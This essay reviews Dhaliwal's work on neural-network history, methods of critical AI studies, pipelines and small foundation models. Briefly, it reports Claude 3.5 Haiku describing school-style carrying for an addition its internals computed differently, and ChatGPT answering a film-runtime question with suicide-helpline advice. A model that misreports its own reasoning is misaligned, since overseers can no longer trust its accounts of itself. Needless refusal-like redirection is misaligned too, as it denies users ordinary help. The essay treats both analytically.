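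A better example than any in the chapter comes from a Coursera course that Hinton taught in 2012. In one lecture he presented RMSprop, a new method for training neural networks. For each weight, the computer calculates a gradient *g*, which measures how steeply the error changes as that weight changes. It also keeps a running average *v* of the squared gradients:

*v* ← 0.9*v* + 0.1*g*²

It then changes the weight by −*ηg*/√*v*, where *η* sets the overall step size. This stops weights with steep gradients from jumping too far and those with shallow gradients from hardly moving. Hinton never published a paper on the method, so researchers cite the lecture slides. An online course can therefore contain original research, as one would expect from Dhaliwal's argument. The two stages are a claim about whether preparing the course helped Hinton find the method, which is less clear.

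Dhaliwal thinks parascientific media also help to produce what he calls neural subjects, people who understand their own thinking in terms of neurons and their networks. They also take artificial neural networks to be the model of machine intelligence and a real challenge to their own intelligence. This can happen without anyone planning it. Teachers present neural networks as the way to do AI, students who want jobs in Silicon Valley have good reason to agree, and journalists and social media users repeat the idea. Other approaches to AI then start to look like a waste of time.

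This is plausible, but Dhaliwal presents no student surveys or interviews. Someone who takes a programming course to get a job may finish it with no new opinion about their own mind. Researchers could ask students how they think their minds work before and after a course on neural networks, and ask students on a database course the same questions.

### Performance, data and hardware

Dhaliwal says he is not drawing "direct causal lines" from parascientific media to the victory of one side. This is wise, because the two cases, both about winners, can show that successful scientists used such media and suggest what they used them for, but not whether using them made any difference.

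The losing side also had parascientific media. Minsky advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* and wrote a popular book about the mind, *The Society of Mind*. He taught a course on the subject at MIT in the autumn of 2011, just as Ng's online class was starting, and MIT put videos of the course online. A fair test would compare what both sides did and how many people they reached.

The more common explanation is that neural networks started to work much better once they had enough data and computing power. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton gave the best-known demonstration in 2012, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a network on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, which took five to six days on two graphics cards. In that year's ImageNet contest, their entry's five best guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the time,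 compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

In the book's introduction, Dhaliwal and colleagues object to histories that blame every setback for neural networks solely on a shortage of processing power. Such histories do leave out many people, including those who collected the photographs used to train the networks and the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who labelled them. But a lead of eleven percentage points over other methods gave researchers a very good reason to switch to neural networks, whatever they had been reading or watching.

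The two explanations are mostly compatible. Better results explain why specialists switched to neural networks, but they are a much weaker explanation for why people outside the field began to describe their own minds in the same terms. Courses and magazine profiles may have influenced those people more.

The explanations do conflict over why students took up neural networks. If the 2012 result and the jobs that followed drew them in, the courses mostly met an existing demand. Dhaliwal's case would be stronger if the courses had created that demand beforehand. Ng's online class did attract a huge audience a year before the contest, but those students had signed up for machine learning in general.

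### Reviews

The bookseller Books Express quotes a review of *Neural Networks* from H-Net Reviews, which publishes reviews of scholarly books online. The reviewer called it a "tightly written little book" and found that it convincingly combined the history of science, media theory and criticism of AI into a fresh account. Booksellers usually quote favorable passages, so the page may leave out any reservations the reviewer had.

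Maddox-Harle (2024), reviewing the book for the art and science organisation Leonardo, found it "rather disappointing". The main complaint was that the title suggests a book about the technology, but most of it is cultural history. Maddox-Harle wanted at least two more chapters on neural networks as they stood in 2024, and larger type. The review is fair warning for anyone who hopes to learn how deep learning works, although the authors never set out to explain it.

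Maddox-Harle praised the writing and scholarship, and thought Suchman's chapter saved the book by turning to present-day issues. But the review misdescribes that chapter in two places. It presents Einstein as a giant of computer networks, when she is a neuroscientist. It also contrasts a "cognitivist" approach to AI with a symbolic one, whereas Suchman argues that symbolists and connectionists are both cognitivists, because both treat thinking as computation inside the head.

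## How to criticise generative AI: writings from 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, Dhaliwal published a review essay, "What Do We Critique When We Critique Technology?", in an issue of the journal *American Literature* on critical AI studies. In *Critical AI*, the issue's editors, Raley and Rhee (2023), wanted the new field to explain how AI systems work and to stop people treating AI as a "marvelous and impenetrable black box". In later work, Dhaliwal cites his essay for points he thinks his colleagues already know, such as that technology is political and that AI companies take labour, writing, water and electricity from people who get little in return.

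In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) complain that critics of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) have brought their methods from older fields without checking whether those methods still work. A propaedeutic is a preparatory lesson. They first posted the short paper in November 2024 and revised it in March 2025.

Offert and Dhaliwal call the errors they find "casuistries". Casuistry originally meant settling moral questions case by case, but now often suggests clever but bad reasoning. They use the word for critics' habit of generalising wrongly from a case or applying an unsuitable theory to it, and they include themselves among these critics.

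### One wrong answer

They begin by asking when generative AI is wrong. ChatGPT may give a false answer to a prompt and a true one when the user enters the same prompt again. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A critic who publishes one bad answer has therefore shown only one of the answers the program could have given to that prompt.

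If a model fails on 2% of independent tries, there is about an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 tries (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). One failure proves that the model can fail, but not whether it does so 2% of the time or 60%. The model's defenders face a similar problem, since someone who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no failures. It helps a lot if the critic reports the number of tries, because two failures in 100 would suggest a true rate somewhere between about 0.2% and 7%.

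Offert and Dhaliwal call this error the benchmark casuistry and blame it partly on the fame of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through typed messages. They point out that Alan Turing's 1950 prediction was about probabilities. He expected that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the computer correctly after five minutes. Offert and Dhaliwal reverse the odds, saying that the machine should win 70:30, when Turing only expected it to fool the judge at least 30% of the time. But they are right that nobody could check such a prediction with a single conversation.

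Offert and Dhaliwal compare the usual practice of hunting for strange answers to red teaming. In security work, a red team attacks an organisation with its consent so that the organisation can fix its weaknesses, and AI companies now hire people to do the same to their models. Offert and Dhaliwal think these critics are doing "humanities red teaming", because once the company fixes the fault, the criticism no longer applies. For example, image generators used to add extra fingers to human hands, and many critics treated this as significant before newer models stopped doing it. One academic project even used the glitch to judge whether war photographs were authentic, although a real war photograph may well show a damaged hand.

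They argue that ordinary users also belong to a worldwide red team, because companies release systems quickly and test them too little. This is a fair complaint about who does the testing. But a quick repair is good for anyone the fault harms, which is a reason to keep publishing faults.

Some outputs also matter however rare they are. If a chatbot reveals a patient's medical record, it harms that patient even if the next million answers are faultless. One such case would also refute a company's claim that its system never reveals private records. In a service that gives a billion answers a day, even a fault in one answer out of 100,000 would occur 10,000 times daily. This is consistent with Offert and Dhaliwal's objection to using one example to discredit a whole system. But they don't distinguish that use from reporting a fault that matters in itself, and a careless reader could conclude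 that single cases are not worth reporting.

They do not want humanities scholars to copy technical benchmarks either. They are scathing about experiments in which people say which of two pictures they prefer and the result is meant to prove that machines can make art. Such a test leaves out when, where and from what someone made the work, which is much of what art historians study.

### Opening the black box

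A black box is a device that people know only by its inputs and outputs. The idea comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Offert and Dhaliwal accept that nobody can easily tell what a neural network does by looking at its weights. But a critic can study how engineers assembled the system and what they took from earlier ones. For example, Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, uses part of an older OpenAI model to turn the user's words into numbers.

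Critics who only try prompts and look at the outputs tend to form what Offert and Dhaliwal call folk theories, which seem to work but do not match how the system works. Offert and Dhaliwal cite Willett Kempton's research on how people understand home heating. Many people turn the thermostat up very high to warm a cold room faster, as if it were a tap. An ordinary thermostat just keeps the heating on until the room reaches the set temperature, so the room warms no faster. But the room does get warm, so people have little reason to give up the theory.

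Offert and Dhaliwal suspect that the black-box story survives because it gives critics a worrying technology to write about and makes companies look powerful. They call this "criti-hype", a word borrowed from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society. Their boldest example is the US Senate testimony of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which they call "a masterclass on corporate propaganda". They make a similar charge against explainable AI, the field that develops ways to explain a model's outputs. They think the field has to maintain the black-box story to promote its methods, some of which they consider spurious. As evidence, they quote a web page where IBM tells customers that not even the engineers can explain what happens inside a black-box model.

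That page is marketing, and the charge fits recent research poorly. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its language models. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. They treated the model as something they could partly understand, and used the swap to test their understanding.

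Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, as taught in school. Internally, however, one set of steps had estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. Anyone who relied on the conversation would have come away with a folk theory. The study supports Offert and Dhaliwal's advice to look inside the system, but it also makes them look unfair to people who do. And they go too far when they say that calling AI models black boxes "could yet not be further from the truth", because Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

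Offert and Dhaliwal also blame the chat window, because an empty box gives no hint of what lies behind it. Dhaliwal had already criticised chat windows in 2023, as a co-author of the paper on VISAR, the essay-planning program.

### From stacks to pipelines

In the 2010s many scholars studied algorithms through their results. Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), for example, showed that Google searches for "black girls" had returned pornography. Offert and Dhaliwal call the book a landmark and agree that the problem it describes is structural, but they object to how critics in this tradition reason from a result to the structure. In what they call the stack casuistry, a critic imagines the system as a fixed pile of layers and treats one failure like a Jenga block whose removal brings down the tower.

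They say this works only if the same input always gives the same output. Generative AI doesn't meet that condition, and neither do most websites, because companies run A/B tests, showing different versions to different users and comparing the results. A critic who goes back the next day may be using a different system.

If this objection is sound, it also applies to the book they praise, since Google was already personalising its results when Noble collected her examples. Asking for repeated observation seems more reasonable. Noble did not rely on a single search, and other researchers have sent the same queries from many accounts to see which results persist. A pattern that lasts for years while the software changes is quite good evidence of a structural problem.

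Offert and Dhaliwal suggest thinking of AI systems as pipelines, chains of computing steps through which data and instructions flow. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong date for an election. The company's software may have added hidden instructions to the question, a search program may have chosen web pages, the model may have written an answer from them, and a filter may have checked it. If the wrong date came from an outdated web page, a critic would be mistaken to blame the model.

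Dhaliwal traces the idea's history in "The Infrastructural Unconscious", his chapter in *Reckoning with Everything*, edited by Merkle and Siegert (2025). He starts in Pennsylvania in the 1860s, where teamsters carried barrels of oil to the railway in horse-drawn wagons and oil companies built pipelines to avoid their wage demands. Following the historian Timothy Mitchell, Dhaliwal sees the pipeline as a technical solution to a political problem.

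In a processor, pipelining means starting one instruction before the previous one is finished. Suppose each instruction has four steps and each step takes one tick of the processor's clock. Running 100 instructions takes 400 ticks if the processor finishes each one before starting the next, but only 103 if it starts a new one at each tick.

Dhaliwal thinks this is closer to an assembly line than to an oil pipeline, because instructions differ from one another and have to keep time with the clock, while oil is uniform and can flow at any speed. He prefers to compare the graphics pipelines that spread in the 1990s to a supply chain, because they involve many devices doing different jobs at different rhythms. He mentions small Chinese garment factories that switch between orders from several brands.

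His main early example is a patent for a pipelined computer that the German engineer Konrad Zuse applied for in 1949. Around then, the US government was handing over the "Big Inch", an oil pipeline from Texas to Philadelphia, to a private company. But Zuse never published on "pipelining" under that name. The English word is on the museum's scan of the patent because someone, perhaps Zuse or an archivist, added it by hand. Dhaliwal takes the handwritten word as a sign of the metaphor's strength. It could just as well mean that the engineering came first and people noticed the likeness to oil pipelines later.

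Dhaliwal says he is not claiming that one caused the other. The "infrastructural unconscious" of his title adapts an idea from the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson, who held that texts carry traces of their historical conditions that the writer never states. Dhaliwal looks for such traces in machines. It is hard to say what evidence would count against such a connection, and the 103 ticks suggest that engineers had a good reason to pipeline anyway. The chapter is more useful for distinguishing kinds of pipeline. *Concretion* (Dhaliwal, 2025) shows a similar interest in process. In this memo, he complains that media scholars constantly meet processes that have hardened into products and fail to notice.

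Pipelines are an imperfect picture of newer AI systems. An oil pipeline normally runs one way, but an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, often uses the result of one step to decide on the next, and may go back and try again. Offert and Dhaliwal present the idea as a heuristic, so they could presumably accept a pipeline with loops.

### Stronger criticism, and for whom

Offert and Dhaliwal insist that they want more criticism of AI. They say its failures "go much deeper than a handful of examples might suggest", but they don't demonstrate any deeper failure.

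They ask critics to be more open to technical fields, and mention Philip Agre, who combined AI research with philosophy during an earlier AI boom. They also want critics to read an AI system, and everything it depends on, as closely as a literary scholar reads a novel. Critics who know only the outputs remind them of Maria Wutz, a schoolmaster in a story by Jean Paul who is too poor to buy books, so he takes the titles from a book fair catalogue and writes the books himself. They ask colleagues to discuss method without fearing that numbers will destroy the humanities.

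They leave readers to put this into practice. A critic might collect 200 answers to one question, count the main kinds, then closely read a few typical answers and the strangest ones. Counting would help the critic avoid mistaking an unusual answer for a typical one, and close reading might reveal assumptions that a benchmark score misses. The paper would have been more persuasive with one completed study of this kind.

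They also ask who the criticism is for. If the message is that technology is bad, most readers in the field already agree. They describe this as a problem of "alignment" between audience and argument, borrowing AI researchers' word for making a system act as people intend. They call the industry's sense of the word "amorphous" but do not discuss alignment research. In these writings, Dhaliwal does not state a position on catastrophic risk from AI, such as a loss of human control.

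Other scholars seem to have used the paper without replying to it. Writing about the Chinese developer DeepSeek in *Am harten Kern* (2026), Fritz cites the paper's claim that AI develops incrementally. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on standard tests and reportedly cost $5.6 million to train. The chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day, and an American investor called the release a "Sputnik moment". But Fritz notes that many of R1's techniques were already in DeepSeek's models from the year before, which supports Offert and Dhaliwal's claim. It also means the $5.6 million leaves out much of the development cost.

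Dhaliwal and Markus Krajewski also wrote about DeepSeek, in a newspaper article that the University of Basel lists as "Wie tief lässt Deep Seek blicken?". The title, roughly "How much does Deep Seek give away?", is a pun on the company's name and a German phrase for being revealing.

### The case for smaller models

R1 was cheap for its abilities, but it is a large model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Dhaliwal's *A few notes on the scalar foundations of foundation models* (2026) is about size. A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Dhaliwal's examples are GPT-4, Claude, Grok and Gemini.

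Dhaliwal retells the Asian parable of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and disagree about what it is. In his version, a student finds a homework machine, a technologist finds the beginnings of artificial general intelligence, an economist finds higher productivity, and somebody's uncle finds a source of fake news. A critical scholar finds stolen writing, underpaid workers and a drain on water and electricity. Dhaliwal thinks all of them except the economist are partly right, and that they disagree because generative AI is too big for any of them to take in.

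His idea of scale includes the number of parameters, the petabytes of material that companies take from the internet, the data centres that process it, and the range of uses that one model is supposed to serve. He compares a foundation model to an archive, which keeps material for purposes nobody has thought of yet. AI companies also transform the material and hope that someone will eventually pay for the result. Meanwhile, their users become beta testers of unfinished software.

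Large models cost so much to train that only a few companies, most of them American, can afford it. Dhaliwal adds that US trade policy has kept researchers in most of the world from getting the most advanced chips, and cites a January 2025 report about restrictions on Switzerland, where he works. That example was out of date when the paper came out, because the US government had dropped those restrictions in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with them. It kept other chip controls, including those on China.

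One of his proposals is to treat generative AI models as objects of wonder instead of tools. He has in mind historians such as Caroline Walker Bynum, who found that Christians in earlier centuries reasoned carefully about relics and miracles. In his view, a surprising output should make the user ask what was surprising and why. He gives the example of several of his students who asked ChatGPT for the running time of the film *Blade Runner* and were advised to contact a suicide helpline.

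This is the kind of anecdote he and Offert had warned against, but he uses it to raise a question rather than condemn the system. The pipeline idea would help here, since either the model or a separate safety filter could have produced the advice. There is still some tension with the 2023 special issue, whose editors wanted people to find AI less marvellous.

He also argues that anything people need from AI can be done without models this large. That claim is too strong, because the largest models do far better than small ones at tasks such as long programming jobs and research mathematics. His claim elsewhere in the paper that small models do well on "many regular tasks" is easier to accept. An archive that wants to sort letters by subject has little use for a model that can also write software.

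Dhaliwal's history of scaling continues the argument of *Neural Networks*. Researchers came to attribute the early failures of neural networks to a lack of data and processing power, and the success of ChatGPT seemed to prove them right. The industry then concluded that it should keep scaling. He sees this as a bet by investors with surplus money and few productive places to put it, and sees no reason for scholars to join in.

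Some of the research he cites against scaling gives him less support than he suggests. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss *L*, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls steadily as the number of parameters *N* grows, provided it has enough data and computing power:

*L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076)

Increasing a model's parameters tenfold reduces its loss by about 16%. This supports his point that progress through size is expensive, but it is also evidence that larger models work better.

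He has a better source in Ian McKenzie and colleagues, who ran a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one task, the model had to end the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but larger models were more likely to write "fonder". The contest produced eleven such tasks, but when Google researchers tested a still larger model, performance improved again on six of them.

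Dhaliwal's ecological argument for small models depends partly on his statement that most of AI's ecological impact comes from training models, not running them. For widely used models, the evidence suggests the opposite. David Patterson and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that running models had used about three-fifths of the company's machine-learning energy over three years, and training two-fifths. If, hypothetically, training a model takes 10 gigawatt-hours and each answer takes 0.3 watt-hours, a service that gives a billion answers a day would use more energy on answers than on training after about 33 billion answers, or about a month. Correcting the mistake barely weakens his argument, because small models generally use less energy per answer too.

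He also prefers small models because people can run them on their own computers without sending private data to a company, and because scholars can build them around the archives they already know. He dislikes the assumption that computers exist to serve us, and would rather see communities make odd, specialised models. He jokes that nothing could be more like us than being "bad at most things and good at only one". He calls this "degrowing" foundation models, after the degrowth movement, whose supporters want rich economies to use less energy and material. He presents it as speculation, and says it is "a big if" whether we have to live with AI at all.

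Other humanities scholars had made a more cautious version of the argument. Klein, Martin, Brock and colleagues (2025) complain in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* that AI researchers make broad claims about language and culture without using what humanities scholars know. One of their eight claims is that bigger models are not *always* better, which a few good counterexamples would be enough to establish. They also warn that openness is "not an easy fix".

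That warning matters for Dhaliwal's plan because he recommends small models that are already trained, often by a large company. Developers also train small models on what larger ones have learned, a technique called distillation that Fritz describes in connection with DeepSeek. A scholar running a distilled model on a laptop may use very little electricity and send no data to anyone, but still depends on a company having built the larger model.
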